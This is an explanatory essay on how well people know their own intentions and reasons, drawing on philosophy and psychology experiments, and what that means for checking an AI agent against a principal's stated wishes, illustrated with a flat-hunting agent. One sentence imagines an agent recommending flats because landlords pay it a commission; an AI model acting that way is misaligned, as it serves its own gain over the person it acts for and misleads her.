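# How Well People Know Their Own Intentions and Reasons, and What This Means for Checking an AI Against Them

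## What a principal's statement of intent reports

Self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of what they believe and want, and of why they act as they do. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how good it is. The question now matters in practice because people use words to assign tasks to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a job over many steps with little supervision. An agent's principal is the person it acts for. A statement of intent is what the principal says they want, plan to do or would count as success, with any reasons they give. Most such statements are sincere, but some are still wrong, so anyone checking whether an AI serves its principal has to decide how far to rely on them.

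A renter asks an AI agent for a shortlist of flats. She writes that natural light matters most to her and that she chose her current flat for its light. She plans to view five places on Saturday and sign for one by the end of the month. She adds that the search will have gone well if she can read at her desk in the afternoon without a lamp. She means all of this, but she has rented three times before, and each time she took the cheapest flat she had viewed, although a brighter one was available for slightly more. Suppose rent decided those choices, so that she would have taken the brighter flat if it had been cheaper, and would still have taken the cheaper flat if both had been equally dark.

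### Four claims in one message

In her message, the renter makes four claims about herself. She states an aim (light above all) and a plan of action (viewing on Saturday and signing within the month). Her remark about her present flat is about the cause of a past choice, meaning whatever made the difference to what she chose, whether or not she knew of it. Her remark about the desk and the lamp gives a standard of success.

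Different facts make these claims true or false, so she can be right about one and wrong about another. Her aim depends on what she wants now. The old leases are evidence about it but do not settle it, since she may have been short of money then or may have started working from home since. In that case she is right that light matters most to her but wrong that it was why she chose her present flat. She could also admit that she has always chosen the cheapest place, say that light comes first from now on, and be right about the past but fooling herself about the present.

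Her plan is different, because even if she dislikes all five flats on Saturday and signs nothing, it was still true that she intended to sign. Her standard of success is partly a forecast of her own reactions, and that forecast can be wrong. She may get a flat where she can read until six without a lamp and regret it within a week because of the traffic outside.

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge is mostly about people's knowledge of why they made a choice, not of what they want. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiments of the 1970s made many researchers distrust people's explanations of their own choices, denied only that people have access to the causes of their attitudes and behaviour. They thought people could know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes. The philosopher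 Peter Carruthers goes further, arguing that people learn of their own beliefs and desires much as they learn of other people's. But evidence that someone is wrong about why she chose her flat does not by itself show that she is wrong about what she wants.

### What she can tell by looking inward

Introspection is learning about one's own mind in a way not open to an outside observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three minimal conditions for it: the process must aim at judgments about mental states rather than directly about the outside world, the states must be one's own, and they must be current or just past. A person may know that they were thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk, but not by present introspection alone.

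That last condition excludes more than it may seem to. The renter can perhaps introspect a longing for a sunny room, but not why she signed a lease two years ago. She has to remember that, and fill any gaps with guesses about what sort of person she is. If she digs out her old leases and notices that she took the cheapest flat every time, she has learned something true about herself, but by a method her landlord could also have used.

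Many philosophers add that introspection has to detect a state that already exists. Suppose the renter had no view about light until she made up her mind while typing the sentence. She may know her aim perfectly well because she has just formed it, but on this stricter view she did not learn it by introspection. An AI agent could not tell from her message whether she had just formed the aim or already held it, though this might greatly affect how long the aim will last.

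### Sincere, and mistaken

A sincere speaker says what they believe. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams counted sincerity as one of two virtues of truthfulness, along with accuracy, the habit of weighing evidence carefully before believing something. A review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds a case in which a speaker has both virtues and is still wrong. Someone shouts that a bear is coming, honestly and on good grounds, but it is an enemy in a bear suit. The renter is less careful than that, since she never looked at her leases, and her sincerity rules out only that she is lying.

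One way people can be wrong about themselves is to confabulate, which means giving a false or ungrounded explanation without intending to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a clinical case, a man called Henry who has memory loss from frontal brain damage. Henry has been married for 30 years but says it has been four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says they are adopted, and he believes it. Healthy people do something milder when they cannot access the causes of a choice and offer a plausible explanation, even though "I don't know" would have been a better answer.

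Researchers disagree over whether a confabulated story has to be false. Bortolotti thinks it doesn't, because someone with no access to the relevant evidence can hit on the truth by accident. She faults the story for lacking support, which seems the better definition. If the renter credits her last choice to light merely because people like light in a flat, her explanation is unfounded even if it happens to be correct.

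Several other mistakes sound exactly like confabulation. To tell them apart, Bortolotti imagines three shoppers in a set-up borrowed from Nisbett and Wilson. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and says it was the brightest.

- Sylvia took the pair because she believed it was the brightest. She is wrong about the stockings and right about her reason.
- Roberto took it because of where it lay, without knowing that position had any effect on him. He confabulates, and ends up with a false belief about the stockings as well.
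- Swati was also swayed by position, but she hears "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she names something that would make a pair of stockings worth having. It is a poor justification, given that the pairs are identical, but she was not trying to describe what moved her.

The renter could have made the same remark about her present flat in any of these cases. She may have wrongly believed that it was bright. The rent may have influenced her choice without her noticing. Or she may be telling the agent what makes a flat good, rather than describing how she made her decision.

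Swati's case depends on the difference between the cause of a choice and a justifying reason, which counts in favour of a choice whether or not it produced the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but the reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax, even though it played no part in her decision. Some causes, such as an item's position on a table, neither count in favour of a choice nor enter the chooser's thinking.

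To predict which flat the renter will sign for, the agent needs to know what causes her choices. If its job is to find her a flat that she has good reason to take, a justifying reason may be more useful, even one that has never influenced her choices.

### Her words and her leases

Economists have names for the two kinds of evidence about the renter. A stated preference is a preference as a person describes it in words or ratings. A revealed preference is one that somebody infers from the choices a person makes. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, apply the pair to people instructing AI agents, and they point out that neither is better in principle. Words can be as precise as one likes, provided the person can find them. Choices spare people that trouble, but a small number of them typically fits many different preferences. Three leases on cheap flats fit a love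 of low rent. They also fit a love of light in somebody who could not afford it. (That rent decided the matter is a stipulation of the story, and an agent with only the leases to go on would have to guess it.)

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. By that definition, choosing the cheap flats means the renter preferred them, whatever she says about light. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the dominant reading in economics and psychology now treats preferences as psychological, although philosophers still dispute what economists mean by the word. If preferences are psychological, the renter's message and her leases are both evidence about her state of mind, and either can mislead.

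### Why checking an AI takes a record of what the principal wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition of an aligned AI. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

The important word is "trying". Christiano's model is a human assistant who does their best for H but sometimes makes mistakes. If the assistant buys apples because they think H likes them, when H prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. Learning more about H would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned. Philosophers would call this definition *de dicto*, because the assistant aims at "whatever H wants", under that description. A *de re* definition would require the assistant to aim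 at the specific thing H wants, in this case oranges.

Two agents could send the renter the same five bright flats, one because she asked for light and the other because the landlords pay it a commission. Only the first is intent-aligned, and it remains so even if she would have been happier with a cheap, dim flat.

Checking what the agent is trying to do still requires some account of what the renter really wants. In practice an examiner has to infer much of what an agent is trying to do from what it does, by asking whether its choices over many cases lean towards what the principal wants, with some allowance for honest mistakes. The renter's wants are in her head, so the examiner needs a record of them to compare the choices with, such as her message, her old leases, or her verdict after the viewings. The record the examiner treats as correct when scoring the agent is the ground truth.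 If that record is wrong, an agent that repeats her mistake will score better than one that has worked out what she really wants.

Christiano called "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying" and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of how users set limits on agents, defines intent alignment differently, as the objective that an agent's actions adhere to the user's goals and values. By that definition, the assistant with the apples has failed, and an error in the record does even more direct damage.

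Developers already use human judgements to train AI models, most familiarly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method exists because nobody can write down a formula for what people value in an answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain win for one side. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score new answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The preferred answer may still be incorrect, because the rater only had to judge it better than the other one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho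 and Hale, 2026) points out that the comparisons also don't record why the rater preferred an answer, or how strongly. The raters are often paid professionals, so the preferences that shape the model may not be those of the person who later uses it.

### Where a sincere statement can fail

A principal may have no settled aim to report. The renter says that light matters most, but if the agent had first asked about her budget, she might have said with equal conviction that rent matters most. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe people's values and preferences as dependent on context and not necessarily stable. If hers are like that, she had no ranking of light and rent before the agent asked, so her answer could not be right or wrong about one.

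Or she may have a settled aim and not know it. Perhaps she has wanted for years to spend little and save, but believes she wants a flat with good light because all her friends talk about light when they talk about flats. More careful wording would not help her, since she would only describe the wrong aim more exactly.

She may also know her aim but be wrong about why she made past choices. She wants a bright flat, and she says she chose her present one for its light, though it is dim. An agent that believes her explanation will treat that flat as a model of what she likes and look for others just as dim.

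Finally, she may know all this about herself and still fail to express it. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller knew that such a layover was unacceptable but did not think to say so. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for how people and agents should work together, recommends that the agent propose its reading of a request and let the user correct it. In its example, an agent suggests flying from LaGuardia, and the user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, a trade-off that the agent could not have known. "Natural light matters most" similarly leaves out how much extra rent the renter would pay for another hour of sun, and whether a bright kitchen makes up for a dark bedroom.

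## How people know what they intend

If a friend asks the renter what she is doing on Saturday, she answers "viewing flats" straight away, without checking her diary or thinking back over how she has behaved this week. If the friend asks why she decided to move this month and not in the spring, she may have to think about it, and two different answers may seem equally likely. Knowing what one intends seems easier than knowing what led one to intend it. Philosophers disagree about how people know even what they intend, and some think people interpret themselves much as they interpret others.

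### What, and two kinds of why

Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, distinguish mental states from mental processes. Intending to go bowling is a state, while deciding to get a sandwich because one is hungry is a process, in which one state causes another. Nisbett and Wilson doubted how well people know their mental processes, but they allowed that someone may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention.

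A person can be right about the state and wrong about the process at the same moment. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, describe an experiment in which Brasil-Neto and colleagues let people choose which index finger to move while a magnetic pulse stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain. People tended to move the finger on the side opposite the pulse, especially when they responded quickly, but they went on feeling that the choice was theirs. They presumably knew which finger they were moving, and missed only the pulse's part in the choice. (Wegner and Wheatley caution that the original study gave little detail on how the researchers assessed that feeling.)

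A "why" question can be about a person's larger aim, though, or about what prompted her. If the renter is asked why she is viewing flats on Saturday, she might answer "so that I can sign for one by the end of the month." That is a larger intention that includes Saturday's trip, and she knows it as readily as she knows her plan for Saturday. She might instead answer "because all my friends have moved somewhere nicer." That is a claim about what caused her to start looking, and she could easily be wrong about it. An agent that asks what the flat is for should therefore get a more dependable answer than one that asks what made her want it.

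People's confidence that they know their own minds is a poor guide to whether they do. In five survey experiments, Kozuch and Nichols found that people do not think they can introspect everything in their minds, but that they overestimate how much they can, particularly for decisions. The intuition that people know their own decisions may be widespread. In unpublished pilot work with the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, Clark Barrett asked whether a woman named Mary could be deciding to go to the well without knowing it. The Shuar thought this was impossible, though they thought someone else could be unaware of it.

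### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She compared this to the way people usually know the position of their own limbs. People can tell that their knee is bent without looking, and someone writing a letter does not have to watch the pen to know she is writing.

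Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain exactly the same words. But if the man has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record, and changing the word does correct it. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the man wrote his list or his wife gave it to him. His own list expresses an intention and hers is an order, but the shopping has to match the list either way.

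The renter's plan to view five flats works like the man's list. If she oversleeps on Saturday and sees only three, she hasn't carried out her plan, but her message was not a false report. If she has left the bookings to the agent, her message is also an order, and the mistake is the agent's if it books only three viewings. A file of her past leases is more like the detective's record, because it is accurate only if it matches what she did.

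Anscombe limited the point to cases where the mismatch between list and basket is the only thing wrong. The man may have written "butter" while meaning to write "bread", in which case the list misstates his intention. Or he may want butter for a recipe that needs lard, in which case the list states his intention accurately but following it will not get him what he is after. So the example does not show that whatever a person writes down is what they intend.

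The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen, trying to make ten carbon copies at once. He cannot tell whether the tenth is legible and may well doubt it. If all ten come out, he made ten copies intentionally, yet he did not know he was doing so. Anscombe's defenders can reply that he at least knew, without looking, that he was pressing hard in order to make ten copies, and that he needed to look only to see whether it was working.

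Anscombe's treatment of failure supports the same conclusion. She imagines a man pumping water to a house who says he is replenishing its supply, unaware that the pipe has a hole in it. In her view, pointing out the hole does not truly contradict him, because the hole only stops him achieving his aim. Someone would contradict him by opposing that aim, for example by answering "oh no, you aren't" and going off to break the pipe with a pickaxe.

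This defence gives up part of the original claim, since pressing hard in order to make ten copies is not the same as making them. That matters little if we only want to know what the renter intends, but the defence doesn't explain how she knows even why she is pressing hard.

### Moran: answering by deciding

The American philosopher Richard Moran's answer, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), builds on a remark by Gareth Evans about belief. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not your own mind. Philosophers call the question about your belief "transparent" to the question about the world, because you answer the first by answering the second.

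On this account, intention works similarly. When the agent asks whether she intends to sign by the end of the month, the renter thinks about the flats on offer, her savings and her notice period, and decides whether to sign. If she answers "Yes, I do", her answer is true because she has decided to sign. A friend who knows her habits might predict her behaviour better than she can, but cannot make up her mind for her. Her answer is therefore partly a commitment, which explains why it would be odd for her to say "I intend to sign, but I haven't decided whether I will."

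Moran borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre the example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can look at his record as a stranger would and conclude, perhaps rightly, that the resolution probably won't last. But if he treats the resolution only as a fact to use in predicting what he will do, he has already begun to give it up, because it lasts only as long as he stands by it. An honest gambler needs to keep both views of himself. If a friend offers to hold his money, he should say both that he intends to stop and that he has failed four times.

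Critics, including the philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman, have objected that a method like this can create the state it is supposed to report. They were writing about belief, but the objection also applies to plans. The renter might decide to move only when the agent asks, just as she might have made up her mind about light while typing. Her answer would then be true, but the agent would learn nothing from it about what she intended yesterday.

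A defender of transparency can reply that people who have made up their minds do not deliberate again each time someone asks, but give the answer they already have. That seems right of most conversations, but the renter would still need some way to tell an old answer from one she has just produced, and thinking about flats and notice periods won't tell her which it is. The objection seems to succeed for questions about past intentions. It matters little for a plan she has yet to carry out, because a decision made a minute ago is as much her intention as one made last week.

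The account also fits some parts of her message better than others. She can settle whether to sign by thinking about whether to sign, but that kind of thinking can't settle whether a sunny room will make her happy. She may resolve to care about light and find in June that she doesn't.

### Carruthers: interpreting oneself

Carruthers, whose view came up earlier, thinks that both Anscombe and Moran credit people with a kind of self-knowledge they do not have. He set out his theory most fully in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, a dissertation that defends it, breaks it into four claims:

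- One mental faculty works out people's attitudes, whether they are one's own or somebody else's.
- That faculty receives only sensory information, which includes mental images and inner speech as well as sights and sounds.
- It therefore has to interpret that information to arrive at most attitudes, including decisions.
- It evolved for understanding other people.

While filling the kettle, the renter hears herself say inwardly "I'll sign by the thirtieth," pictures boxes in a hallway and feels her stomach tighten. On this account, these experiences are evidence of her intention, not the intention itself. The faculty combines them with what she knows about her lease to infer that she intends to move. Her friend on the phone makes the same inference from her tone of voice and the same facts about the lease. The renter has more evidence, because her friend cannot hear her inner speech or feel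 her stomach tighten, but both use the same method. The renter does not notice herself interpreting, so she feels that she simply knows what she intends.

Carruthers thinks the process gives people knowledge of their own minds but is "not very reliable", and he leaves open whether they know their own attitudes better than they know other people's. His theory is most directly about decisions, which Rimkevičius defines as events that end reasoning about what to do and give rise to an intention. The intention is a standing state, which the renter has even while asleep. Rimkevičius holds that people know their standing states through their passing ones, so on this view the renter knows her plan for the month only through the thoughts and feelings in which it shows up.

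The theory makes testable predictions. Children should become able to attribute a given attitude to themselves and to others at the same age, and damage to one of these abilities should come with damage to the other. The most distinctive prediction is that people who receive misleading sensory cues should attribute to themselves attitudes they do not have.

The most common objection is that all this is hard to believe. Carruthers replies that evolution would have given people a false belief that their minds are transparent to them, because a mind that allowed for errors about itself would be more complicated and no more accurate. This would explain why people have the intuition even if it is wrong, but it isn't evidence against the intuition.

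Work by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt is harder to dismiss. He gives people beepers that go off at random moments and asks what they were experiencing just before the beep. Some describe a definite thought that came without words, images or any other sensation. If they are right, they know an attitude of their own without any sensory basis, which Carruthers's theory rules out. Carruthers replies that they may be interpreting their situation too quickly to notice. Someone looking at two boxes of cereal when the beeper goes off, for example, could confidently infer from them that she was wondering which to buy. But almost every situation offers some such cue, so it is difficult to think of a report that would count against his theory.

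A defender of Moran could reply that when the renter says inwardly "I'll sign by the thirtieth", saying it is the decision, so she has nothing to interpret. Carruthers denies this because the sentence does not settle the matter by itself. It leads to a signature only if she also believes she has decided and wants to stick to her decisions. But this is a very demanding standard for a decision. People do make decisions about what to do next month, even though they would carry out hardly any of them without some disposition to stick to them.

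Rimkevičius argues that experiments on free will support Carruthers, because they suggest that people work out their own intentions from mental imagery and from what they perceive after acting. Most of those experiments involve very small movements.

### Libet's clock

The most famous of them is by the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) tested whether the conscious urge to move comes before or after the brain begins preparing the movement. Six students took part, though one's brain recordings were too poor for much use. Each watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the student was to flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning when, and then report where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting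 to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins before voluntary movements. A single recording is too noisy to use, so the researchers averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements.

The readiness potential began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge in series where students said every movement had been spontaneous, and about 800 milliseconds before it in series where they had planned some of the movements ahead. The urge came roughly 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

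Whether the readiness potential or the urge to move comes first depends partly on technical choices. *Lost in time* (2015), a replication, found that with one method of dating the potential's start, the urge came first for one participant. It also argued that researchers cannot base causal claims on averages.

A more serious challenge concerns what the signal is. In 2012 the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed that activity in the brain's motor areas drifts up and down at random, and that a spontaneous movement happens when the drift crosses a threshold. In their model, over each short step of time Δt, the level of activity x changes by

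Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. The last term is random noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c is the size of the noise. The push alone is too weak to reach the threshold, so the noise determines when x crosses it.

If we line up many runs of this model at the moment of crossing and average the activity beforehand, the average climbs slowly towards the threshold and looks like a readiness potential. It climbs because the average includes only runs that ended in a crossing, and leaves out many similar rises that fell back before reaching the threshold. If the crossing is the decision, the model places it within about 150 milliseconds of the movement, close to when Libet's students said they felt the urge.

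Schurger's team tested the idea by asking people doing a Libet-style task to move as soon as they heard a click, which came at unpredictable moments. If brain activity is always drifting, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold for moving. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that began before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for it.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an October 2026 review by Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, says that the measurement of the readiness potential stands but its causal interpretation has been refuted. "Refuted" may be a little strong when the case against that interpretation is a rival model that fits the data, but nobody can now take an early signal as proof of an early decision.

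Even if Libet's interpretation is right, the experiment would not show that people are wrong about what they intend. The students said they wanted to move their hands, and they moved them. The nearest thing to a failure was a few movements that three students said had surprised them, with no urge beforehand. The researchers offered the students several words for the experience, including "intention" and "decision", and the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". They had already formed an intention when they agreed to sit in the chair and flex their wrists 40 times.

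### Moving the moment of decision

Reports of when the urge occurred are easy to shift. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people acted, to mislead them about when they had moved. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, the time they reported was after their muscles had begun to move. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video, and delaying the picture by 120 milliseconds made the reported time of the decision 44 milliseconds later.

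Matute, Cubillas and Garaizar (2017), in *Learning to infer the time of our actions and decisions*, found the same effect with a longer delay. They analysed data from 49 students who pressed the space bar while watching a Libet clock and then marked when they had decided to press it.

| When the tone sounded | Average reported moment of decision |
|---|---|
| No tone | 24 ms before the key press |
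| At once | 11 ms before the key press |
| 500 ms later | 28 ms after the key press |

A decision to press a key cannot come after the press, so the students must have worked out its timing partly from the tone. Carruthers's theory predicts this sort of error, in which a misleading cue leads to a mistaken judgment about oneself. But delaying the tone by half a second moved the average report by only about 40 milliseconds, so the students relied on much besides the tone. They also improved with practice, and by the last ten delayed trials they no longer placed their decisions after the key press.

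Reports of this kind can also be informative. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues had people judge moving images and set a clock to the moment they felt they had decided. A model fitted to those times predicted how accurate the judgments were, which it could hardly have done if people had made the times up. The comparison is loose, because these people were deciding what they saw rather than what to do. The beeps also affected only people's sense of when they had decided, and the students in Matute's study still knew that they had decided to press the space bar.

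### A stop that somebody else made

Wegner and Wheatley studied something closer to intention itself, the feeling of having willed an action. They argue that people have this feeling when a thought about the action comes just before it and matches it, and no other cause is obvious. In their example, you look at a tree on a windless day and think that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving it.

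To test this, they sat each of 51 students opposite someone who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. They were supposed to stop about every 30 seconds, and each would then rate how much they had intended the stop, on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop." The students heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

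On average, the students rated the forced stops 52 per cent intended. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards. When the accomplice let the students stop where they liked, the cursor did not stop significantly closer to a toy when they had heard its name, so the students had probably not steered towards the swan themselves.

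This is the most direct evidence here that people can feel they intended something they did not do, but it is weak. The accomplice often failed to force the stop properly, so each timing had 27 to 40 usable responses, and only eight students had usable responses at all four timings. The effect of timing was narrowly statistically significant.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Students rated the stops they were free to make themselves at only 56 per cent. Both averages are near the middle of the scale, where a sensible person might put a mark when two people have their hands on the same board and it isn't clear who stopped it. Each student was moving the mouse and had agreed to stop it at about that time, but they misjudged how much they had contributed to one particular stop. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Other researchers have primed people with the outcome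 of an action just before they acted and then measured their sense of control, with mixed results.

The opposite mistake is better documented. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand of someone with a severe speech disability over a keyboard. *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* recounts how helpers were controlling the typing without realising it. Wegner and Fuller produced a similar effect in the laboratory by asking students to answer easy questions by sensing a partner's finger movements. The partner could not in fact hear the questions, but the students got 87 per cent right and gave the partner 37 per cent of the credit.

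These cases show that people can lose track of who is doing what when another person's hand is involved and they have been told to expect that person to act. Those conditions won't apply to the renter, who will be alone when she picks up the pen to sign. Wegner concluded from such cases that conscious intentions are never among the causes of the actions they match, but the cases don't support anything so general.

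### From the next second to the end of the month

None of these experiments asked people about a plan for the following week, and Wegner and Wheatley's theory implies that such plans would work differently. They estimate that a thought has to come within about 3 seconds of an action, or at most 30, for the action to feel willed. In their example, a woman thinks of tipping a bowl of soup over her boss's head, forgets the idea, and does it days later. They expect that she would have little sense of willing it unless the thought came back just beforehand. They also cite the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's suggestion that someone who plans to go when the light turns green may then go automatically, with no feeling of deciding.

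By ordinary standards, though, a plan made days ahead is a clear case of intention, and a court would call it premeditation. The feeling that these experiments measure can therefore be absent even when someone clearly has an intention, so it is a poor test of whether the renter knows what she is planning for the end of the month.

The errors in timing hardly matter at that scale either, because it makes no difference to the agent if the renter misjudges by a twentieth of a second when she decided to move. But she might work backwards from what happened next, as people did in the experiments. Two weeks after writing her message, she has forgotten most of what went through her mind that evening. She has a viewing in her calendar and an email to her landlord, and she may conclude from these that she had made a firm decision when she was only considering one. However, she has far more to check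 her conclusion against than a student who had only half a second and a beep, and she has time to correct it. These experiments cannot show whether people are more or less accurate about long plans than about finger movements.

Long plans also differ from wrist movements in how they affect other decisions. The American philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions about the future are useful because people do not keep reconsidering them and can fit other plans around them. If the renter means to sign by the thirtieth, she will probably not book a holiday for that week, and she will start to worry if she has no viewings arranged by the twentieth. She and anyone who knows her can use such signs to tell a plan from a daydream fairly well. If she tells the agent she is moving and then renews her broadband for two years, she may still be sincere, but she should wonder whether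 she has really decided.

She can also know her plan and still be bad at predicting whether she will carry it out. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man says he is going to bed at midnight, and a friend answers that he won't, because he never keeps such resolutions. The friend may well be right, but this does not show that the man has misreported his intention. An agent deciding whether to book a removal van needs to know both what the renter intends and how often she follows through, and her past behaviour may be a better guide to the second than her word.

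If the agent asks her on the twentieth whether she still means to sign, and she says yes, she may be reporting the plan she made at the start of the month, or she may have let that plan lapse and be deciding afresh because the agent asked. Either answer is enough for the agent to book the van. But to know whether it was right to turn down a short-term let on her behalf the week before, the agent needs a report of the earlier plan.

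## Explaining choices whose causes went unnoticed

If the agent asks the renter what she was planning last week, she has to remember it. But she may never have noticed what made her choose her present flat, so she may have nothing to remember when the agent asks why she took it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their choices, judgments and feelings without having noticed what caused them, and that they seldom realise this.

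If you ask someone her mother's maiden name, she can answer at once, but if you ask how she came up with it, she can usually say only that it came to her. By the 1970s, psychologists had good evidence that people are aware of the results of perception and memory, but not of the processes that produce them. Several had suggested that the same is true of choosing and judging, though all their evidence was about perception and memory.

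An obvious objection was that people don't go blank when someone asks why they took a job or why they like a friend. They answer fluently, and surely they are sometimes right. Nisbett and Wilson's account of this has four steps:

1. Something influences a person's choice. She knows what she chose, and often knows that the influence was there, but she does not observe the one affecting the other.
2. When somebody asks why she chose as she did, she looks for something that would plausibly make a person choose that way.
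3. She judges what is plausible by theories that she mostly shares with the people around her, such as that worry keeps people awake.
4. If she remembers the real influence and her theories cover it, she names it and is right. Otherwise she names something else, and this can feel just as much like introspection.

In one of their examples, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his six worst enemies weren't there. The check uses private information, but he still hasn't observed the people causing his enjoyment. His explanation may well be correct. Similarly, a man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him knows why he dislikes the stranger, but anyone who saw it could give the same reason.

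### Cords and detergents

In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier asked for another. Most then got stuck. After several minutes of wandering about the room, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

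When Maier asked people how they had thought of the solution, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even when Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. Some people saw the decoy before the real hint, the swinging cord, and all of them credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even the people who correctly named the real hint may have been guessing, since people given a more plausible candidate preferred it. That suspicion is reasonable, but the decoy might have helped in combination with the real hint even if it did not help by itself. The experiment also used a single puzzle about objects in space, which people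 may find unusually hard to put into words, as Nisbett and Wilson point out.

They therefore ran a series of small studies, mostly with verbal materials. In one, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to bring a particular word to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked to explain their answers, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

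When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students said they probably had. To see whether these students had really noticed something, Nisbett and Wilson took the number who reported an influence on each word and divided it by the number the pair had influenced. They called the result an "awareness ratio". They estimated the second number by subtraction. Suppose that 8 of 40 students who learned "ocean-moon" say "Tide", against 4 of 40 who did not learn it. The pair then seems to have influenced four students. If nobody reports an influence, the ratio is zero, and if all eight do, it is 200 per cent. In the study, the ratios ran from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more people reported one than the pair seems to have influenced.

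This is good evidence that the students could not tell when a pair had affected them, but weaker evidence that their explanations were false. Subtraction estimates how many students the pair influenced, but not which ones. In my invented figures, as in the real averages, half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, so a student who said "my mother uses it" could have been in that half and correct. Even a student the pair did influence might not have said "Tide" if he had grown up with another brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient for an answer, and that something else may have mattered more.

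### Stockings and the irritating accent

The stocking experiment, the source of Bortolotti's three shoppers, was partly an accident. Nisbett and Wilson were testing whether the smell of clothes affected people's opinion of them, and found that position did instead. They set up what looked like a consumer survey in shops and asked passers-by which of several garments was the best quality, and why. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the garment furthest to the right, and they chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost.

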